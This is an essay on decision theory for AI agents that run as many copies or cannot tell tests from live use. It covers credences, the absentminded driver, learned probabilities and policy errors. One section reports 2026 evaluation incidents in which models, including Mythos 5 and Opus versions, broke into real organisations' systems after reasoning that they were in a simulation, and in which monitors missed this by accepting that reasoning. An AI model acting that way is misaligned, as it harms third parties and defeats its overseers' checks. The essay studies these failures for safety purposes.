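In percentage points, however, the two pairs' margins between credence and threshold differ more as the number of copies grows. Suppose the operator is equally likely to run one instance or a thousand, and an action gains 3 for each of the thousand but loses 2,500 if there is only one. Acting is worth 250 on average. With CDT, an instance needs a credence of 0.9988 that there are a thousand, and GT gives 0.9990, a margin of 0.0002. With EDT, the threshold is still 5/11 and the credence is still 1/2, a margin of about 0.045. A CDT instance that rounds its credence to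 99% calculates 0.99 · 3 − 0.01 · 2,500 ≈ −22 and declines. If it rounds up to 100%, it acts however large the loss might be. A builder who uses GT with a large fleet should therefore have the program store odds, or their logarithm, instead of rounded probabilities.

This kind of error cannot arise when the maker computes the policy before deployment, or when an updateless instance calculates exactly from its prior, because neither method uses a self-locating credence.

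### Credences learned from data

A builder may train the credence instead of deriving it from a rule, and the training then picks the rule for her. Suppose the maker has a test fleet whose cars, unlike those on sale, record each call and the type of driver. At each call, a model gives a careless driver probability r. It scores ln r if the driver turns out to be careless and ln(1 − r) if not. If the trainer adds up the scores of all calls, the average per car is

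½ · 2 ln r + ½ · ln(1 − r)

which is highest at r = 2/3. If she averages the scores within each car before adding up the cars, the average is

½ · ln r + ½ · ln(1 − r)

which is highest at r = 1/2. Squared error gives the same two answers, as does any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Only the weight of each call matters, and people often choose it for reasons that have nothing to do with decision theory.

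For example, an engineer may remove near-duplicate calls from the training data, or keep one call per car so that heavy users don't dominate. Either step can turn a thirder into a halfer, and if the assistant uses CDT, it then intervenes gently. Even if the operator of the thousand instances keeps up to ten examples per task, the model learns a credence of only 10/11 that there are a thousand instances, and a CDT instance refuses any action whose possible loss is above 30, when the correct threshold is 3,000.

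Ordinary validation won't catch the problem if the engineer draws the validation data in the same way as the training data. A model that outputs 2/3 is perfectly calibrated on a sample of calls, because two thirds of calls come from careless drivers, and a model that outputs 1/2 is perfectly calibrated on a sample with one call per car, because half of the cars have careless drivers. A better check is to give the model an input with no clues about the driver and look up which decision rule goes with its output.

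Averaging within each car does not always produce GDH either. Suppose the assistant can tell whether it is raining, and that it rains on half of all calls, independently of the driver and of any other call. GDH asks how likely each type of driver is to have at least one rainy call. The probability is 3/4 for a careless driver and 1/2 for a careful one, so the credence in a careless driver is 3/5 when it rains. A careless driver with at least one rainy call has 4/3 of them on average. EDT therefore values a firm intervention in the rain at

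3/5 · 4/3 · 3 − 2/5 · 5 = 0.4

and the assistant intervenes firmly, as it should. But a trainer who averages over all of a car's calls, rainy and dry, gets a credence of 1/2 in the rain. EDT then calculates ½ · 4 − ½ · 5 = −0.5 and chooses the gentle intervention. To get GDH, she has to average only over those calls in a car that look the same to the assistant.

Learning can also correct for an error in the maker's assumptions. If the maker wrongly believes that careless drivers call once but trains the credence on all recorded calls, the learned credence is still 2/3, because careless drivers make two thirds of the calls. A CDT assistant considers only the present call, so it never uses the maker's wrong number of calls and intervenes firmly, which is correct. An EDT assistant with a learned credence of 1/2 still needs the number of calls to evaluate its action, so it uses the wrong number,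 gets −1 and intervenes gently. CDT has this advantage only where the effects of the calls add up, which they don't for the absentminded driver.

### Tests in which nothing counts

An instance that can't tell a test from the real task also needs a credence in being live, and it may get this badly wrong. Whether that matters depends on what has value in a test. Suppose that only live outcomes count and that acting carefully is better than acting carelessly by g in a live run. If the instance gives probability λ to being live, CDT values care at

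λ · g + (1 − λ) · 0

For any λ above zero, this is positive exactly when g is. EDT and the ex ante calculation multiply g by the probability that a live run happens, which doesn't change the sign either. An instance that is 99.9% sure it is in a test should therefore make the same choice as one that knows it is live.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, explicitly assume that simulated agents care about what happens in their simulated world only for its effect on the real one. They also distinguish an AI agent's uncertainty from human uncertainty about living in a simulation. People who learned that they lived in one would have to revise their whole picture of the world. The agent already knows that someone simulates it and how the rest of the world works, and is unsure only about its own position.

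The agent's credence matters again if taking care reduces value in every run. Suppose one of N runs is live, and taking care reduces value by k in each run but prevents a harm h in the live one. An instance that uses CDT with GT gives credence 1/N to being live, so it takes care if h/N > k. EDT and direct optimisation compare h with kN, which gives the same condition. If k = 1, h = 50 and N = 20, taking care in every run has a net benefit of 30. An agent that believes there are 100 runs doesn't take care, so its maker loses that benefit. An agent that believes there are 20 runs when there are 100 takes care, which loses 100 to prevent a harm of 50.

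The builder decides whether k counts in a test. If the cost is computing time, tests incur it too. If it is only a delay for an imaginary customer, she should leave it out of the utility function. Care is then worthwhile whenever h is above k, whatever the agent believes about the number of tests.

### Tests that have consequences

An agent's conduct in a test can also affect the real world, because someone observes it and reacts. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an agent that is tested before deployment. If each of the two possible tests has a probability of 80%, the agent does best by acting well about 55% of the time. If it believes that the probability is 95%, it does best by acting well about 71% of the time, and if it believes that nobody tests it, it always misbehaves. So overestimating the probability of being tested improves the agent's conduct when the tester punishes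 bad behaviour, whereas it made the agent in the previous example careless.

Kovarik and colleagues get two agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma by having them first watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. If the simulated agents had nothing to watch, the real agents would know that they were real and that their choice couldn't influence anyone, so they would defect. The simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level, such as 1%, that the device doesn't start another one. Agents at any level can't tell whether they are real or simulated.

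However many nested simulations an agent has watched, its credence in being real is then 1%, because a chain that has reached that length ends there with probability 1%. Suppose both agents cooperate unless one of the simulations showed a defection. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, defecting gains 1 if the agent is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and stop cooperating, and the real pair ends up with 1 each instead of 3. The advantage of cooperating is

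0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 1 = 1.97

Cooperating is better as long as the agent's credence in being real is below 2/3. A simulated agent that mistakenly believes it is real defects, and the mistake spreads up to the real agents. The same device can also support unfair arrangements, in which one agent must accept occasional exploitation because the other would otherwise stop cooperating.

### Evidence that the policy did not provide for

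If a builder fixes an agent's policy in advance, the ex ante standard doesn't help her choose what the agent should do in situations she considers impossible. The agent will also follow the same instruction in situations she failed to tell apart.

Suppose the maker thinks it 80% likely that careless drivers call once and 20% likely that they call twice. The expected number of calls is 1.2, below the threshold of 5/3, so she ships an assistant that intervenes gently. Every car later receives a report that the fleet averages 1.5 calls per car. An assistant that updated on this report would switch to firm interventions, and so would one following a table with an entry for the report. Without that entry, the assistant keeps intervening gently even though the car has the information needed to correct it.

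An assistant that updates can work out the answer when the report arrives, even if nobody listed it beforehand. Suppose the report is a hundred times more likely if careless drivers call twice. The odds on two calls then rise from 1:4 to 25:1, a probability of 96%. The assistant switches because this is above the 2/3 it needs. This also works for an updateless agent that calculates on the spot, as long as its response to the report affects nothing outside the case it is in.

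Updating cannot correct a prior that leaves a possibility out, because Bayes' rule gives no answer after evidence of probability zero. An overconfident prior only slows learning. If the builder had given two calls a probability of 0.1%, one report would raise it only to 9%, and the assistant would stay gentle. A second, independent report would raise it to 91%. The builder should therefore reserve some probability for her own mistakes, including errors in what she tells the agent about its surroundings.

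### What models took to be real in the 2026 tests

An updating agent also has to read the evidence fairly. Models can fail to do this, as happened in 2026 in security tests that required them to find a piece of secret data in a fictional network. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of such a test and into a real company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In this first account, Anthropic said that the models had mistaken live systems for parts of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet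 were real. It then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it found gave the year as 2026.

In September, Anthropic revised this account. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It also regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

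This experiment helps to separate a wrong credence from a wrong way of using one. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth b whether the run is a test or live, and that a harmful step does damage H if the run is live. The step is worth taking only if λ, the agent's credence that the run is live, is below b/H. If H is a thousand times b, the agent should stop unless it is more than 99.9% sure that it is in a test. Mythos 5's initial assumption that it was in a test was reasonable, since its prompt ruled out internet access and only six of the 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. If an instance started with a credence of six in 141,006 that it was live, then saw evidence a thousand times likelier on the real internet than in a test, its credence would rise to only about 4%. The expected damage would already be 40 times the benefit, so Mythos 5 had reason to stop even if it still thought that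 it was probably in a test. Anthropic names recklessness as a fault alongside biased reasoning, and a model that gives H too little weight will carry on at almost any λ.

Two other models were instead wrong about what they had permission to do, so a better estimate of λ alone would not have stopped them. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit a task that had become impossible, failed, and then broke into a third party's machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, when the model was questioned later, it said in 79% of its answers that the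 machine was built for the exercise, and in the other 21% that it was real but part of the exercise. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, called the model fundamentally confused about what was happening.

AISI is more cautious about its own incident, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with Mythos 5 responsible for 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It says it cannot yet be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its analysis so far is mixed. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, read AISI's technical report as describing agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away the evidence against it. They found similar reasoning in a simulated office, where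 agents assigned staff to projects. The agents frequently acknowledged evidence against their own claims and still concluded that the claims were not false. This makes the problem less likely to be specific to hacking exercises, although the office was also simulated and the agents often remarked that they might be under evaluation.

A single run is weak evidence of what a model will do in this situation. An internal Anthropic research model concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet, then realised that the target it was attacking was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. When researchers later restarted the model from points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time.

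In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The result therefore doesn't show whether they would make the same statement and take the same actions on a live system. Testing that would require a simulation that the models could not distinguish from a live system.

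A wrong belief can also spread to the system meant to catch it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 that saw each output from the run in isolation were much more likely to recognise a real system. A builder who wants a second opinion on whether a run is live should therefore show the raw outputs to a separate instance of the same model, which has no exercise to finish, and leave out both the task and the first instance's reasoning.

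She can also make the decision depend less on the answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". That claim turned out to be false, and each model then had to decide what else in its prompt to doubt. An instruction to stay off the internet applies both in a test and on a live system, so an instance can follow it without knowing which one it is in.

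## When the agent is wrong about its own policy

An agent may know its surroundings well and still be unsure what its own program will do. An instance that uses CDT with GT needs to know its policy both to work out how often it reaches each point of its information set and to predict what later instances will do once it has acted. A small program can read its policy from a file, but a language model has no such file and has to estimate how often it would choose each action, perhaps from logs of earlier runs.

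### A small error with a large effect

Suppose the absentminded driver believes that he continues with probability q at each intersection. By the same calculation as for a known policy, CDT with GT gives continuing an advantage of

(4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

This is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when q is above it. All instances run the same program, so if they have the same q, they make the same choice.

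| Believed probability of continuing | Score of exiting | Score of continuing | What every instance does | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | continues | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.75 | continues | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | has no reason to change its policy | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.65 | 1.53 | exits | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | exits | 0 |

A slightly suboptimal policy loses little value. The ex ante value of continuing with probability p is 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so a driver who continues with probability 0.6 gets 1.32 on average. If he only believes that he continues with probability 0.6 and then chooses the action with the higher score, he always continues and gets 1. If he believes the probability is 0.7, he always exits and gets 0.

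The jump occurs because CDT scores only the present action, so unless exiting and continuing score the same, one of them beats every mixture. At q = 2/3 the two scores are equal, so every mixture has the same score. The driver therefore has no reason to change from continuing with probability 2/3, but also no reason to prefer it to any other probability. A program that breaks ties by always picking the first action on its list would still go wrong.

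The driver uses q both to calculate his credence and to predict his action at the next intersection. Correcting only one of these uses is not enough, because either mistake alone makes every instance continue. When he uses q = 0.6 for both, continuing has an advantage of 0.25. If the maker supplied the correct credence of 3/5, perhaps from a test fleet, but the driver still used 0.6 to predict his action, the advantage would be 0.12. If he predicted his action correctly but calculated his credence from 0.6, it would be 0.125.

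Better measurement doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the driver follows the best policy, and his program estimates q from a log of 100 past decisions. The estimate will typically miss 2/3 by about 0.05, and it's about as likely to be too high as too low. If all instances read the same log, they all continue or all exit, which is worth about 1/2 on average. A log of a million decisions would give a much closer estimate, but it would still be slightly too high or too low. If each instance drew its own sample instead, about half would continue, and the value would be about 1.25. Copies usually share their errors, and here shared errors do much more harm than independent ones.

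Schwarz argues in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) that the driver's change of mind at the intersection depends on thirding and that halfers face no paradox. But a halfer who uses CDT still switches abruptly from continuing to exiting as q, the probability he assigns to continuing, rises. If he divides his credence in each journey evenly between its intersections, the two actions are equally good at q ≈ 0.743, so he continues at q = 0.7 and exits at q = 0.8.

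### Correcting a little at a time

Suppose the operator measures each night how often instances continued and installs whichever action CDT with GT then recommends. If the fleet starts at q = 0.6, every instance continues the next day. The operator then measures q = 1, so every instance exits the day after. Then q is 0, and they all continue again. Each night's measurement is accurate, but the correction based on it makes it out of date. On average, the fleet earns 1/2.

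If she moves the probability only a little each night, in proportion to 4 − 6p, the fleet converges to p = 2/3, because the correction shrinks as p approaches 2/3 and changes direction beyond it. With a step of one tenth of 4 − 6p, p goes from 0.6 to 0.64, 0.656 and 0.662, and each step removes 60% of the remaining error. This is gradient ascent on the ex ante value. It fails if the step is too large. At 0.4 times 4 − 6p, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the fleet ends up alternating between 0.2 and 1.

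An instance that keeps no records can't correct its policy gradually, but it can ignore small differences in score. If it departs from its policy only when another action scores at least 0.3 higher, it keeps the policy whenever its estimate of q is between about 0.59 and 0.75. With a log of 100 decisions and a true policy of 2/3, the estimate falls in that range about nine times in ten. The rule also keeps a policy of 0.75, but this loses only about 0.02.

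### What the driver may take as given

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those at the intersection, but deny that the two are inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein report that, on this view, the driver takes his action at the other intersection as given and knows that the same reasoning applies at both.

The first half of this argument allows the driver to believe anything about q, but the second half requires his belief to match the action he chooses. If he starts from 0.6, he concludes that he should continue. He must then conclude that he also continues at the other intersection, so q is 1, which contradicts 0.6. If he starts from 0.7, he concludes that he exits at both intersections, which contradicts 0.7. Only 2/3 is consistent with the action he chooses when he believes it. An instance that reads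 q in its documentation and calculates once, without checking that the result agrees with q, can make a mistake that Aumann and colleagues' driver can't.

Wei Dai notes in a 2009 LessWrong post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that in other problems several policies can pass the check, although only one may be best when judged in advance. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just follow the plan, either by remembering it or by working it out again at each intersection.

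Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) changes the example so that nobody has to decide. A car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. At the start, the passenger gives probability 1/2 to leaving at the first exit. When she finds herself at an intersection without knowing which, GT assigns probability 2/3 to the first, so her probability of leaving there falls to 1/3 although she has learned nothing new. Her credence depends on the car's exit probability just as the driver's depends on his policy. But being wrong about that probability doesn't change where the car goes.

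### Errors that remain with EDT

When an EDT driver who uses GDH considers continuing with probability α, he assumes that he does so at both intersections, so α replaces q everywhere in the calculation. The score of α is then its ex ante value, so the best α is 2/3 whether he believed he continued always, never or half the time.

This works only if the program substitutes α for the old policy, as the GDH formula does. An agent could instead look up what usually follows when it takes an action. The LessWrong post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an agent choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it takes the $5, calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 involves dividing by zero and may return any number. If that number is low, the agent takes the $5, which confirms its belief. An agent that learns from its own logs has the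 same difficulty with actions it has never taken, but it can avoid this by occasionally trying every action.

Even with the substitution, an EDT instance has to know what the agent does at its other information sets. In the game with ex ante value 5·L·R·X + R·Y, suppose opening sessions choose among L, C and R, and later sessions choose between X and Y. If an opening session expects X, it mixes L and R evenly, which is worth 5/4 if later sessions play X but only 1/2 if they play Y. If it expects Y, it plays R, which is worth 1 if later sessions play Y but 0 if they play X.

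Both expectations are reasonable, because EDT with GDH accepts both an even mixture of L and R followed by X, and R followed by Y. Each session may be following a policy that makes sense as a whole, but they lose because they follow different policies. An opening session that thinks X and Y equally likely does best by playing R with probability 0.6 and L with probability 0.4. Its expected payoff is then 1.2 if the later session plays X and 0.6 if it plays Y, so it gives up a little of the best outcome to avoid the worst.

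CDT with GT has this problem too, and it is also sensitive to errors about the opening set. Suppose an instance correctly expects X but believes that it plays L with probability 0.45 and R with probability 0.55. The scores of L and R are then proportional to 0.55 and 0.45, so it plays L on every visit and gets 0. If it swaps the two probabilities, it plays R immediately, then X, and also gets 0.

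An instance can also misjudge its later self by assuming that the later self will share its present intentions. Halpern and Pass discuss the match-nature game, an example from Piccione and Rubinstein. A fair coin selects left or right, and the agent sees the result. It can stop and get 2, or it can continue, forget the result and guess which side it was. After left, a correct guess gives 3 and a wrong one −6. After right, a correct guess gives 4 and a wrong one −2. The best policy is to stop after left and, after right, to continue and guess right, for an expected payoff of ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3.

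An instance that has just seen left may think it would do better to continue and call left, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But the instance that makes the call doesn't know about this change of plan, so it follows the policy, calls right and gets −6. If every instance that sees left reasons this way, the ex ante value falls from 3 to −1. Both matched pairs recommend stopping, provided the instance is right about what its successor will call.

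### Fixed policies, noise and updates

A table computed before deployment avoids all these errors, because an instance that looks up its probabilities never has to predict what it will do. The table can still fail if the instances don't follow it exactly.

Suppose a fault makes the driver's program choose at random one time in five, like the medication in one of Cooper and colleagues' examples. If the table says to continue with probability 2/3, the driver actually continues with probability 0.8 · 2/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.63, and the value falls by only 0.003. If the builder knows about the fault, she can write 17/24 in the table so that the driver continues with probability exactly 2/3. In a language model, the sampling temperature can reduce the value more. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each action with its learned probability. At 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, so the driver continues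 with probability 0.8 and gets 1.28 on average. At 0, the model always takes its most likely action, so the driver always continues and gets 1. An operator who lowers the temperature to make answers more predictable may not realise that she is changing the policy.

Noise lowers the expected payoff more when the best policy has no randomness and the payoff depends on what the sessions do together. For example, suppose two sessions get 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. If each follows its policy 90% of the time and otherwise uses the old format, the policy of always using the new format is worth 0.81 · 2 + 0.01 · 1 = 1.63 instead of 2.

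An update can change one entry in a policy without changing the entries that depend on it. Suppose the shipped policy in the L, C, R game is to play R and then Y, which is worth 1, and the builder finds that it is better to mix L and R and then play X. If the new release reaches the later sessions first, the opening sessions still play R while the later ones play X, and the value drops to 0. If it reaches the opening sessions first, the value is 1/2 until the later sessions are updated too. A runtime can avoid both losses by keeping each task on the release it started with.

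### Copies that compute different optima

An updateless instance does not need to know its policy in advance, since it works out the best one and follows it. This works only if the copies arrive at the same policy. According to Halpern and Pass, an agent with perfect recall can recompute the best plan whenever it acts, and if several plans are equally good, it can follow any of them. An agent with imperfect recall can't always do this.

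Halpern and Pass show this with a symmetrical version of the match-nature game, in which stopping pays 2, a correct call pays 3 and a wrong one −6, whichever side the coin landed on. There are two best policies. One continues only after left and then calls left, and the other continues only after right and then calls right. Each is worth ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5. An instance that makes the call can calculate both policies but can't tell which one the earlier instance was following. If every instance chooses between them at random, one that continues gets an average of −1.5, and the ex ante value is 0.25. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop whatever the coin showed, which is worth 2.

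A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first policy in alphabetical order, solves this problem if all copies search in the same way. The rule may fail when the copies' searches are approximate. In the L, C, R game, copies that start their searches in different places may reach different policies, one the even mixture followed by X and another R followed by Y. Rounding can also determine which of two policies of nearly equal value a copy chooses. In the problem with two numbered copies that must choose different letters, copy 1 may find "A for 1, B for 2" while copy 2 finds "B for 1, A for 2". Both then choose A and get nothing.

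Such differences are harmless for the driver. If he computes 0.65 at one intersection and 0.68 at the other, his expected payoff is 1.27 or 1.39, depending on which comes first, and 1.33 on average. The copies need to agree exactly only when several policies are good but mixing them is bad. The builder can then have one copy compute the policy and store it where the others can read it. This doesn't prevent the builder from deleting user data, because a policy computed before any copy has observed anything contains no information about users.

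### Agents that cannot randomise

A driver without a random device has only two policies, always exiting and always continuing. CDT with GT tells him to deviate from whichever one he believes he follows, so his choice always contradicts his belief. If a program's documentation says that it always continues, the program always exits and gets 0. If the documentation says that it always exits, the program always continues and gets 1, which is the best result available without randomness.

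Cooper and colleagues study a version of CDT that requires an agent to be content with its choice once it expects to make it. They allow their agents to randomise partly because this version works badly otherwise. With randomisation, there is always at least one policy that such an agent can follow and correctly expect to follow. Lambert and colleagues prove a corresponding result for games with several forgetful players who each control only their present action.

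An agent without a random device can randomize using an irrelevant detail of its input. In Dai's solution to the driver's problem, the program receives a random string and exits for one third of the possible strings, so a deterministic program continues with probability 2/3. A software agent could use the last digits of a request number in the same way, as long as the number gives no information about its situation.

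The way calls are numbered affects the payoff. Suppose each call gets the next number in sequence, the starting number is equally likely to be odd or even, and the driver continues on odd numbers and exits on even ones. If the first number is odd, he continues, gets an even number at the next intersection, and exits there to get home, for a payoff of 4. If it is even, he exits immediately and gets 0. His expected payoff is ½ · 4 = 2, compared with 4/3 for the best policy with independent draws.

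This corresponds to a game that Itzhak Gilboa proposed in reply to Piccione and Rubinstein, with two separate agents, either of whom may act first. In one equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which is also worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the driver in their problem cannot achieve this payoff. They are right if the intersections look exactly alike, but request numbers make them look different, even though the driver still can't tell which comes first. A builder who finds such a detail should therefore include it in the information sets and optimise again, instead of using it only as a substitute for a coin.

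### Situations the policy rarely reaches

Some information sets come up only if an earlier instance makes a mistake. If the policy never reaches a set, GT and GDH would both have to divide by zero to give a credence there. Tewolde and colleagues leave those credences undefined, and their equilibrium conditions don't constrain what the agent does there. An instance that finds itself in such a set knows that something in its model is wrong, often the assumption that every instance carries out the policy perfectly.

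If the policy reaches a set only occasionally, the credences exist but may be unreliable. An instance that computes an action's CDT score from the slope of the ex ante value must divide by the expected number of visits to the set. If the agent visits the set once in a thousand runs, a rounding error of 0.001 in the slope becomes an error of 1 in the score, which may be enough to reverse the choice. Tewolde and colleagues warn that this division may make the error very large, and they prove their result on finding approximate equilibria only for problems where the expected number of visits is either zero or at least some known positive minimum. The driver's problem qualifies because he always reaches at least one intersection.

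Misjudging how often the program makes mistakes can also distort the credences in a rarely reached information set. Suppose an instance finds that a file is missing. A disk has failed in one run out of 10,000, and the only other explanation is that an earlier instance deleted the file by mistake. If the instance believes that it makes this mistake once in 100,000 runs, it gives a failed disk a credence of 10/11. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the correct credence is 1/11, so the instance usually replaces a working disk and leaves the faulty program running. No run passes through this information set twice, so both matched pairs make the same error. A table contains the error too if its builder believed the same rate when she computed the entry. But she can measure the rate in test runs, whereas an instance that meets the situation once has to rely on its own estimate.

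Halpern and Pass describe a way to choose instructions for situations that a perfect agent would never reach. They use Reinhard Selten's idea that a player's hand may tremble, so that every action has some small probability. In the modified problem every information set is reachable, so the best policy must specify a sensible action at each one. They then shrink the probabilities of trembling towards zero and take the limiting policy. They prove that at least one such policy exists in every finite game, with or without perfect recall. It is optimal in advance when there is only one player, and it also remains optimal at each information set, including those the player expects never to reach.

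Halpern and Pass let an instance consider changing its instructions only at its own information set and at later sets that the agent can't reach without passing through it. The instance that has seen left in the match-nature game therefore can't plan to call left, because instances that have seen right make their call at the same information set. For the driver, they evaluate a new policy from the first intersection on, so 2/3 remains optimal whatever he previously believed about his policy.

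In the match-nature game, testing one information set at a time still accepts a worse policy, worth 2.5, in which the agent continues after left, stops after right and calls left. When Halpern and Pass allow changes at several information sets together, only the policy worth 3 passes.

The method doesn't determine how likely one mistake is compared with another. If two mistakes lead to the same information set but call for different repairs, the best instruction depends on which mistake is more common. Halpern and Pass require only that some sequence of shrinking probabilities supports the policy, so either repair can meet their requirement. A builder who has logs of her agent's mistakes should use their observed frequencies in the calculation instead of letting the probabilities shrink to zero.
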